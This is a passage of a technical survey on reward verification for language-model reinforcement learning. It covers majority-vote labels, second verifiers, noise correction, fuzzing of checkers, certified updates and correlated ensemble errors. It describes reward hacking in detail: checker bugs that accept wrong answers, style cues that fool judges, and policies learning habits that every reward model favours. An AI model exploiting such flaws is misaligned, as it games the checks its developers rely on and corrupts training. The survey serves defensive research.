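*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these methods into one training framework and sorts them by whether they choose data before training, construct labels during it, or filter unreliable labels afterwards. T3RL would belong with the methods that construct labels, while CARE both buys and filters them. The experiments include neither method, so they don't compare the two directly.

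These results show the value of filtering majority labels. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on majority labels alone averaged 42.7% on maths benchmarks, and full supervision averaged 46.7%. GeoMin, which uses true labels for 10% of the problems, reached 47.9%. It learns from those labels how the policy's activations differ between right and wrong samples, then keeps only the majority labels that fit the pattern.

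Yang and colleagues also tested a loan-credit task with 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. On a scale where using the labelled examples alone scores 100, adding majority labels for the rest scored 97 and GeoMin scored 114. The absolute scores are confidential, so it is hard to judge how much these differences matter in practice.

One result in *DE-Venus* seems to contradict the finding in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that uncertainty rules perform poorly. A method called PivotTrace bought labels for the most uncertain 29.3% of problems and scored 49.5% on maths benchmarks, 0.3 points above full supervision. But it also discarded the 42.1% of problems on which the policy seemed most certain, so the policy earned no reward for confident errors on them. Keeping them gave 48.9%, so discarding them did not lower the score. PivotTrace also set its cut-offs using a few labelled problems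 from across the whole range of uncertainty, and it measured uncertainty by shifts in the model's attention instead of by votes.

### When the policy is its own reward model

A policy trained against a separate reward model can't exploit the model's confident errors until it finds them. Majority labels come from the policy's own answers, so its most common mistakes are rewarded from the first update.

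A test in *DE-Venus* suggests why this is harmful. Yang and colleagues replaced some true labels with either answers the policy was unlikely to give or wrong answers it had given. They describe the second kind as the harder case because training can reinforce such answers. Wrong majority labels are always of this second kind.

Training also changes what the confidence score means when the score measures how often the policy's own answers agree, because each update changes the policy producing those answers. Developers might set the threshold at six votes because answers with six votes were right 95% of the time before training, but a few updates later, six votes could be much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

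Some methods go further and protect unanimous answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues save a prompt's samples the first time they all agree. If a later vote produces a different answer, they train the policy back towards the saved one. This raised a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, so the saved answers were presumably right more often than the new ones. But if the policy was unanimously wrong the first time, this rule would undo its later correction.

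Using a separate model to vote would weaken the loop. Co-rewarding, one method in *DE-Venus*, takes its labels from a copy of the policy that updates more slowly, so each policy update has less immediate effect on the next vote. However, the copy initially makes the same mistakes as the policy, so it can slow the rise of a wrong majority without detecting the error.

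## Second checks for rejected answers only

When a maths problem has a reference answer, a short program can extract the final answer from the policy's response and compare it with the reference, so training doesn't need a majority vote or a learned judge. This *rule-based checker* uses almost no compute and replaces the cheap reward model. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one. Developers have therefore built systems that keep the checker's acceptances but can send its rejections to a second verifier, so escalation depends on the verdict instead of on uncertainty.

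### Right answers in an unexpected form

A rule-based checker compares strings or parsed formulas, and the same answer can take many forms. If the reference is the interval (−∞, −5), the checker may reject "k < −5". It may also reject "84/13 days" when the reference is 6.46, or "stopped" when the reference is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often". Programmers can add a rule for each case, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, list 31 kinds of mismatch. The most common involve ordinary language in one of the two answers, followed by formatting and notation. (This is Zhangchen Xu, not the Zhenghao Xu who built the router for preference models.)

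To measure how many rejected answers were actually correct, researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of over 250,000 maths problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly marked final answer. Two larger language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one that had been wrongly judged correct.

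The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers it rejected. The checker could have accepted at most about 774,000 of the roughly one million responses, so it rejected at least 10% of the correct ones.

The errors matter most on hard problems. Early in a training run on 5,000 of them, Prime Verifier rejected every response for about 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for 35%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all earn 0, so Prime Verifier's errors removed a usable signal on about 15% of prompts.

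### TinyV

TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 159,000 examples to spot these mistakes. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects a response, and "True" changes the reward from 0 to 1. The program therefore runs before the language model, the reverse of the usual order. The model can be small because it only compares two answers and doesn't have to solve the problem.

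Xu and colleagues trained two policies with and without TinyV. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

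Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The training problems had also produced false rejections, so the conditions favoured TinyV. Language models graded HardVerify-Math and labelled TinyV's training data, so any leniency they share would inflate the result. Still, TinyV added only 6% overhead to training, which is reasonable if many answers are hard to match.

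### Correcting the reward for a noisy checker

A second approach keeps the checker's verdicts but changes how the policy learns from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker as a noisy channel that flips the true reward with fixed probabilities. Let R* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R be the checker's verdict. The false-acceptance rate ρ₀ is the chance that R = 1 when R* = 0, and the false-rejection rate ρ₁ is the chance that R = 0 when R* = 1.

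A right answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀. One formula covers both cases:

E[R | R*] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · R*

Subtracting ρ₀ and dividing by the bracket gives a corrected reward whose average equals the true one:

R̂ = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. An accepted answer now gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7, or −0.143. The average reward is 0.8 · 1.286 − 0.2 · 0.143 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 · 1.286 − 0.9 · 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one.

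The correction doesn't identify which judgments are wrong, so each false acceptance still earns the full reward for an acceptance, which is now 1.286 instead of 1. In standard GRPO the correction has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undo it. Cai and colleagues point this out and use a fixed scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

If the error rates are constant, the noise should slow uncorrected training but not change its direction, because it multiplies the average policy gradient by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ (the J of *Rate or Fate?*). But in one test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the corrected reward raised it to 31.2%.

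A second version of the correction needs only ρ₁. It multiplies each response's gradient by ρ₁ after an acceptance and by ρ₁ − 1 after a rejection. With ρ₁ = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the update makes wrong answers less likely and shifts the lost probability to right ones. This version reached 31.9% in the same test.

To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues use TinyV as an *appeal verifier*, which reviews a random 10% of rejections. They multiply the number it overturns by ten to estimate the total number of false rejections. They then calculate ρ₁ by dividing this estimate by the sum of the estimate and the number of accepted answers, assuming that every accepted answer is right.

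They tested this on four policies with a real rule-based checker. Each figure is the average score over six maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Language model judge alone | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
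| Checker with appeals and correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone made three of the four policies worse, which seems to conflict with TinyV's results. But Cai and colleagues appealed only a tenth of rejections. They also trained on DeepScaleR, a dataset that Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify, so there were probably fewer false rejections to recover.

The correction depends on errors being unrelated to how an answer looks. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers overall but 95% of those in one style. The corrected reward for wrong answers in that style averages (0.95 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 1.21, which is more than a right answer earns. Cai and colleagues derive the general form of this bias and recommend strengthening the verifier if superficial cues predict its decisions. In their format test, only false rejections varied with format, so it doesn't cover the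 more dangerous case of false acceptances that depend on style. The paper does cite evidence of this weakness in language model judges, which had false-acceptance rates of 35% to 67% when an answer opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

### A thousand answers, before and after appeal

An invented example shows which errors a second check can and cannot fix. Of 1,000 answers, 400 are right and 600 are wrong. The rule-based checker rejects 20% of the right answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, and all 650 rejected answers go to a second verifier. The last column shows the results if this verifier overturns 90% of the false rejections but also accepts 10% of the wrong answers it checks.

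| | Checker alone | Perfect second verifier | Fallible second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers rewarded | 320 | 400 | 392 |
| Right answers refused | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 30 | 30 | 87 |
| Wrong answers refused | 570 | 570 | 513 |
| Wrong share of rewarded answers | 8.6% | 7.0% | 18.2% |

Even a perfect second verifier leaves the 30 false acceptances in place, because it checks only rejected answers. A fallible one adds 57 more, and all 87 wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones.

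The fallible verifier still raises 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ from 0.75 to about 0.84, which is the relevant measure if the errors are random. If the 87 wrong answers share a feature that the policy can learn, their number matters more, and it has almost tripled. The estimate of ρ₁ would also be too high. Appealing a random tenth of the rejections would overturn about 13, which implies about 129 false rejections and a rate of 129 / 479, or 27%, when the true rate is 20%.

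Reviewing the 350 acceptances would take fewer checks than reviewing the 650 rejections, and only a review of the acceptances could find the original 30 errors. The number of appeals is no better than the escalation rate as a warning sign, because a fall in appeals can mean either that more answers are right or that more wrong answers are being accepted.

Reviewing only rejected answers is reasonable for maths problems with short reference answers. A wrong number seldom matches the reference by accident, and TinyV checks only the final answer, so a policy has few ways to make it accept a wrong one. Reviewing only rejections is harder to justify when the checker must parse a longer output or run it.

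### Looking for false acceptances before training

Developers can search for false acceptances without training a policy. One way is *fuzzing*, a standard software testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed checkers for maths answers, tool calls written in JSON (a structured data format), and short Python programs.

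For each kind, Ray wrote one checker with intentional bugs and a stricter one without them, then ran both on the same generated answers. An answer that the buggy checker accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit. The bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. The maths checker took the first number anywhere in the response, so it passed answers that mentioned the right number and then concluded with another. The JSON checker looked only for the required keys, so a call to the wrong tool could pass. The code checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that printed the expected text without computing it.

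Ray then fixed the checkers one step at a time and measured the share of wrong answers that they still accepted.

| Checker | With bugs | After each fix |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%; reject contradictory answers: 23%; compare numbers exactly: 0% |
| JSON | 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%; its arguments: 37%; extra keys: 25%; duplicate keys: 12%; require an exact object: 0% |
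| Code | 55% | Ignore printed text and check returned values: 26%; add hidden tests: 0% |

These rates describe test cases that Ray designed to trigger the bugs, not the answers a policy would write. A rate of zero means only that no generated case got through. The ranking of the fixes is more useful, since one or two checks removed most of the errors in each checker.

Ray also ran cases through existing open-source tools. Math-Verify, a common maths checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but wasn't properly marked as the final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the cases, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. In practice, stricter rules are likely to reject more unusual but correct answers, which appeals could recover. The appeal verifier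 would need fuzzing too, because it receives nearly every wrong answer.

Two small optimisation experiments tested whether optimising for reward alone leads to answers that exploit the bugs. The first sampled answer templates, kept those with high rewards, altered them and repeated. The second was a *tabular* policy gradient, which stores one adjustable number per template and raises it when that template earns more reward. With the buggy maths checker, the tabular policy ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. For JSON, the figures were 1.00 and 18%. Policies trained on the strict checkers ended with over 90% of their answers accepted.

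This setup is very different from training a language model. The tabular policy chooses from a fixed list that already contains the exploits, so it never has to discover one. A separate search found a maths exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, roughly what blind guessing would achieve if three quarters of the templates were exploits. A language model has to produce the exploit itself and may fail to, as the earlier experiments with answer lengths showed. Ray makes no claim about exploit rates in real training.

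### Certifying the updates that go through

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews doubtful acceptances as well as doubtful rejections. The system scores each proposed update using the first verifier's confidence and other observed signals. It admits the update if the score is high, appeals to a second verifier if the score is middling and budget remains, and otherwise abstains, which leaves the policy unchanged. After an appeal, it admits the update only if the second verifier agrees with enough confidence.

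An update is *harmful* if it rewards a wrong answer or penalises a right one. Limiting the size of updates makes a harmful one smaller but can't reverse its direction, so Hu and colleagues try to exclude harmful updates. They also certify, with a stated level of confidence, that at most a target share k of the admitted updates is harmful.

1. They fix a list of m candidate rules, each with its own thresholds.
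2. They run every rule on n separate calibration records and store its decisions.
3. Only then do they add the true labels. For each record, b is 1 if the rule admitted the update, and h is 1 if it admitted a harmful one.
4. A rule passes if

mean(h − k · b) + √( ln(3m / δ) / 2n ) ≤ 0

The first term is negative if the harmful share is below k. The second term allows for chance variation, where δ is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. Similar bounds cover the share of updates admitted and the number of appeals. Among the rules that pass, the system uses the one guaranteed to admit the most updates. If no rule passes, it abstains on everything.

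Their main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a target of 8% and a policy of 0.8 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Updates admitted | Harmful share of those | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 70.5% | 100% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| Admit at random | 69.8% | 41% | 9.6% | 1.01 |
| Score threshold, no certificate | 72.7% | 38% | 12.4% | 1.03 |
| Certified threshold, no appeals | 73.2% | 32% | 7.5% | 1.04 |
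| Full system | 74.1% | 41% | 7.0% | 1.16 |
| Second verifier on every update | 73.5% | 74% | 6.7% | 1.38 |

In the third row, updates that passed an uncertified threshold were harmful more often than updates chosen at random, which is a reason for caution about confidence-based rules in general. The policy trained on those updates still became more accurate than one trained on every update, so the share of harmful updates doesn't predict accuracy well. The full system's lead over checking every update is small given that the comparison used only three random seeds, but it needs fewer checks.

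Certification needs a lot of labelled data. At the full system's rates, the first term of the bound is 0.41 · (0.070 − 0.080), or about −0.004. For 95% confidence and a single candidate rule, it takes about 113,000 calibration records to bring the allowance for luck down to about 0.004. Even a rule that admitted the same share of updates, none of them harmful, would need about 1,900 records. Labels are free on GSM8K because it comes with reference answers, but they would be expensive on the tasks where a developer most needs a second verifier.

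### When the policy changes after calibration

The certificate covers a specific sequence of answers from a specific source, and Hu and colleagues require a new one whenever the source, the verifier or the task changes. In reinforcement learning, every update to the policy changes the source. A developer can postpone the need for a new certificate by training for a while on a stored batch of answers, as Hu and colleagues' protocol does, but the existing certificate doesn't cover the next batch.

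There is little room for drift. Suppose 7% of admitted updates reward confident errors, and the odds of such an error grow by a factor of 1.42 with each update, as in the invented example at the start of the report. The harmful share would reach almost 10% after a single update, and the observed scores would not show the increase.

Hu and colleagues tested a change of task, but not a policy that had learned to exploit its verifier. On SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, a certificate carried over from the original task let through 10.7% harmful updates, above the 8% target. Recalibrating on the new task lowered this to 7.4% and raised accuracy from 61.3% to 63.2%.

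The proposed remedy is to renew the certificate. Renewing it for each new batch of answers from the policy gave 75.3% accuracy at 1.47 times the basic cost, and renewing it periodically gave 74.9% at 1.25 times. Each renewal needs fresh labels, and all the certificates in a run share the same total δ. If δ were split equally among 100 renewals, each would need about twice as many records as a single certificate. Another option is to use statistical methods that control errors over a changing stream of outputs, which combine easily with random checks.

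Unlike appeals of rejected answers, renewal covers updates that the system admitted with confidence, because the calibration records include them. New labels can therefore reveal whether the policy has started to exploit the verifier. But the certificate limits only the average, so a run could meet the 8% target at every renewal even if all its harmful updates rewarded the same mistake.

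## Ensembles whose members make the same mistake

Much of the appeal of ensemble disagreement is that, unlike renewing a certificate, it needs no fresh labels. But a disagreement rule relies on the reward models making different mistakes, and experiments with language reward models only partly support this assumption.

### Using disagreement to choose labels

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether developers could use disagreement between ensemble members to choose which human labels to buy. Their reward models compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiment. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, then fine-tuned the whole network on its own random half of the data.

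At each step, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels in total. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most, and another chose the one with the least confident prediction. A third picked a member at random and followed its highest predicted reward. Over five runs each, none of these methods significantly beat choosing at random.

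That result could have come from the task, because no selection rule can do much better than chance if all the comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore measured directly how well an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could calculate an ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 for the smallest ensembles, which had three members. The highest correlation was 0.36, with 42 members, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error.

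Even this result may overstate the ensembles' performance, because any mistake they shared with the model used as ground truth counted as correct. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated against human labels, but the spread of the predictions was a poor guide to which ones were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models separately instead. They also noted that an earlier ensemble method had helped on about three quarters of a set of robotics and Atari tasks.

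The experiment covered one task, and its reward models were weak by current standards. Even when trained on all the data, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with human labels only 62% of the time. The explanation has held up better than the numbers, because other researchers later tested it.

### Separate pretraining and shared habits

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried the suggested remedy. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A *pretrain ensemble* combined five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a *fine-tune ensemble* combined models from the same run.

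The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising documents without contradicting them. The reward models for the first two learned from comparisons, so their raw scores had arbitrary offsets, the same problem that led Xu and colleagues to use a pairwise model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which makes scores from different members comparable.

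Separate pretraining did help. In one test, the largest reward models each picked the best of several Reddit summaries, and a still larger reward model compared those choices with the original policy's summaries. The choices won 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. Pretrain ensembles also gave the best trade-off between reward and distance from the original policy in reinforcement learning.

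But policies still found features that the whole ensemble rewarded. On the assistant task, the share of replies in list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so annotators had not favored them. The increase occurred when the reward was the ensemble's mean score, and also when it was the score of a single member, for three of the five members. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. Policies rewarded for avoiding contradictions wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for contradiction.

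These figures measure how often the policies used each feature, not how closely the members' scores agreed on it, and a list is not in itself a mistake. But Eisenstein and colleagues show one wordy reply that fails to answer the user and that all the reward models rated as good, so a rule that checks replies only when the members disagree would leave such a reply unchecked.

Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Measures based on distance from the training data, like the one in Xu's router, are meant for this situation.

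These reward models all had the same architecture and, within each task, the same fine-tuning data. Newer work casts doubt on whether a more varied ensemble would do better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantial dependence among the errors of more than 350 language models. It also cites Kohli's analysis of nine frontier judges from seven model families, which together were worth only about two independent votes.

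### Dividing an error into two parts

The main contribution of Afrin and Shihab, whose paper dates from August 2026, is to work out what disagreement measures. Suppose J reward models score an answer of true quality q, and a developer has put their scores on a common scale. The score from member j is

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where c is the shared error and uⱼ is that member's own error. In the simplest version, both kinds of error average zero over the policy's possible answers to a prompt, all of them are independent, and every member's own error has the same variance.

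The mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the members' own errors. The variance of its error is therefore

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves the first one alone. The gap between one member's score and the mean is uⱼ − ū, because q and c cancel. If D is the average squared gap, its expected value is

E[D] = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The shared error does not appear in this formula at all. To compare ensembles, let σ² be the total error variance of one member, and let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors, which here equals the shared part of σ². The two results become

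Var(mean error) = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

E[D] = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

The expected disagreement and the error variance of the mean add up to σ², so the expected disagreement is exactly the error variance that averaging removes. The table shows the figures for four reward models, as multiples of σ². The last column gives the number of independent reward models whose mean would be equally accurate.

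| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

An escalation rule with one fixed threshold would call the tool more often for the ensemble in the first row than for the one in the third, although the error variance of the first ensemble's mean is about a third as large. A developer who compared the two by escalation rate would find that the third ensemble, which is riskier, looked more confident and cost less to run. Adding members would hardly help, since the mean of 100 reward models with a correlation of 0.65 still has a variance of 0.65.

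Disagreement could still be useful within a single ensemble if it identified the answers with the largest errors. At a correlation of 0.65, however, the members' own errors contribute only 0.09 of the 0.74, and the rest is shared. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of error are independent. If unfamiliar answers increase both, strong disagreement also indicates larger shared errors, and is more useful than these figures suggest.

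Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. If a system samples K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most √(2v · ln K), where v is the variance of the mean's error. This bound assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and it excludes any constant offset for the prompt. For the best of 32 answers, the bound is 2.3σ when the members' errors have a correlation of 0.65 and 1.3σ when the correlation is zero. Afrin and Shihab do not extend the bound to unrestricted policy training, because a policy can move towards answers on which the errors no longer average zero.

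### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

In this invented example, four reward models score two answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Error of the mean | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8, 8, 7, 9 | 8 | +6 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 1, 9, 3, 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

A rule with a threshold of 5 sends B to the tool, although B's mean score is right, and accepts the score for A, which is 6 points too high.

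Now suppose that A's true quality were 8. Reward models with no shared error could give it the same scores of 8, 8, 7 and 9. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether A was a good answer scored by an accurate ensemble or a poor answer scored by an ensemble with a shared error of 6.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds generally. They raise the true quality of some answers and lower that of others, so that the changes average zero, and then subtract each change from every member's error on that answer. The scores and anything calculated from them, including the mean and the spread, stay the same, but the shared error changes. Neither more reward models nor a cleverer formula can solve this problem. The developer needs outside information, such as a tool's verdict, or a justified assumption about how the errors arise.

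Errors in an imperfect outside check can look like errors shared by the ensemble. A developer estimates each reward model's error by subtracting the check's verdict from the model's score, so any error in the verdict appears in all the differences. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab found that the estimate rose to 1.626 as the check became noisier. Using two checks with unrelated errors kept the estimate at about 0.62. Two similar language models would not have unrelated errors, but an exact verifier and a learned judge might.

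This problem affects the correlation of 0.65. Afrin and Shihab obtained it by fitting the formulas to two reward models, with a third as the check, so the third model's errors may have inflated the correlation. The fit also predicted a disagreement of 0.147, but the measured value was 0.176. The 0.65 is therefore better read as an illustration than as a typical value. In another test, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, but that test also used a learned model as the check.

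### An audit with known answers

The GSM8K maths problems come with reference answers, so checking an answer doesn't require a learned model. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, write 32 answers to each of 320 problems. They scored the answers with five reward models, then picked one answer per problem under each of six rules for combining the scores. The results cover 120 problems they had set aside for testing.

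| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean of all five | 12 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Perfect choice among the 32 | 44 |

The mean of five reward models beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overestimated the quality of the selected answers less. Also accounting for disagreement among the five got one more problem right, which could easily be chance.

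SmolLM2 solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to select. The audit covered one task and one policy, and it tested selection, not escalation. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting disagreement against error to show where members agree but are wrong, but they did not include such a plot for these problems.

They also tried to use the known answers to certify a limit on the error of the selected answer. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for chance was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the certificate was not useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs, similar to the calculation for *Audit-First VAPO*.

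Afrin and Shihab revisited Gleave and Irving's question in a small experiment. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on preference pairs, choosing prompts either for the most ensemble disagreement or at random. Selecting by disagreement scored higher in all three paired runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% interval for the average difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The ensemble's mean labelled the pairs in both cases, so selecting disputed prompts added no outside evidence. The experiment neither confirms nor overturns the earlier negative result.

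### Policies that fool only some members

Disagreement between reward models is a good warning if the policy's exploits work on some of them and fail on others, and there is decent evidence that this can happen. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a single reward model to train a policy to summarise Reddit posts, the 25 reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs. Agreement was lowest between reward models from different pretraining runs. A rule that compared the reward model in use with a separately pretrained one would probably have called the tool more often as training went on.

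*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a Qwen3-14B policy trained on GSM8K problems, with the average score from three smaller Qwen3 reward models as its reward. The paper reports that the policy quickly finds responses that fool "some but not all" of the reward models. Such responses would widen the spread of scores and trigger escalation.

The published data do not show this directly. Sahoo and colleagues give average spreads of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 for three runs, which differed in how strongly earlier training had held the policy to a reference model. These figures compare runs, so they do not show the spread growing during any one run, and the paper gives no scores from individual members. Its main evidence is that measured damage rose with the strength of the earlier restraint, but three runs would fall into that order by chance one time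 in six.

The measure of damage is also doubtful. It is based on the normalised reward minus the normalised accuracy, and this difference was negative for most of training. A negative difference means the reward lagged behind accuracy by the paper's definition, yet Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the reward overstating accuracy. The claim about fooling some members remains plausible for this setting, but it is closer to a hypothesis than a result.

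The settings differ in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| | One T5 reward model | Mean of five T5 reward models | Mean of three Qwen3 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between reward models | Pretraining or fine-tuning seed | Pretraining seed | Random sample of the preference data |
| Task compared with the reward models' training | Same | Same | General preferences, then maths |
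| Reported result | Agreement fell during training | Policies adopted habits that the members all rewarded | Average spread of 1.80 to 2.09 |
| Likely effect on a disagreement rule | More tool calls | Shared habits pass unchecked | Unclear |

The choice of reward is probably the most important difference. Suppose the first of four reward models gives one answer 4 undeserved points, while all four give another answer 1 undeserved point each. If the reward comes from the first model alone, the first answer gains 4 points and the second gains 1, so training favours the error that the other three models don't make. If the reward is the mean of the four scores, both answers gain 1 point. The disagreement D is 3 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

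Adding an escalation rule makes the two answers' rewards unequal, because the tool removes the first answer's unearned reward but leaves the second's. This can still be an improvement, since shared errors may be harder to find.

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same simple cues, such as length. On an unfamiliar task they have fewer shared cues to rely on, so their scores may differ more. This might increase disagreement in the maths setting, although all three reward models there came from the same pretrained model, which tends to reduce disagreement.

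A developer could try to preserve the first pattern by keeping one separately pretrained reward model out of the mean and using it only to detect disagreement. But if its score decides which answers the tool checks, it also influences the reward, so training would favour errors that it shares with the others. None of these studies tracked individual members' scores through a run with escalation, so how quickly one pattern replaces the other is unknown.

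### Penalising doubtful rewards

Developers without a suitable tool can reduce an uncertain reward instead of checking it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposed one such method in April 2026. It scores an action as

J = μ / (1 + λ · (α · σₘ + β · σₕ))

Here J is the discounted score, μ is the ensemble's average estimate of the action's value, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, and σₕ is the spread of human annotators' ratings. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the discount, while α and β weight the two kinds of spread. Other methods simply subtract the spread from the average.

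The next table applies these ideas to invented scores from four reward models. It leaves out the human ratings and sets λ · α to 1. In this example, the tool is always right and checks only disputed answers.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Discounted | Mean minus spread | With escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, members agree | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right, members disagree | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 |
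| Wrong, members disagree | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong, shared error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Escalation distinguishes the two disputed answers, whereas a penalty lowers both by the same amount. But all the methods give full reward to the shared error. In Singha's formula, zero spread makes the denominator 1, so the score does not change. Singha lists this as a design requirement, which is sensible if low spread means that a reward is reliable.

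A penalty can even increase the reward for shared errors relative to honest attempts. If the invented example at the start of the report used a penalty instead of the tool, and the penalty cut the average reward for honest attempts from 0.60 to 0.45, confident errors would reach half of all outputs after about nine updates instead of 13.

The discount worked well in Singha's experiments, which used simple grid worlds and simulated robots instead of language models. In the largest grid world, some squares were traps that gave a reward but harmed the true objective. The discount cut visits to them by 93.6% compared with a standard learning method. However, the human ratings came from three simulated annotators, and Singha programmed one of them to rate the traps erratically, so the uncertainty was high exactly where the reward was wrong. The theory similarly assumes that reward error stays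 within a bound that rises with uncertainty, which leaves little room for a large error on which everyone agrees.

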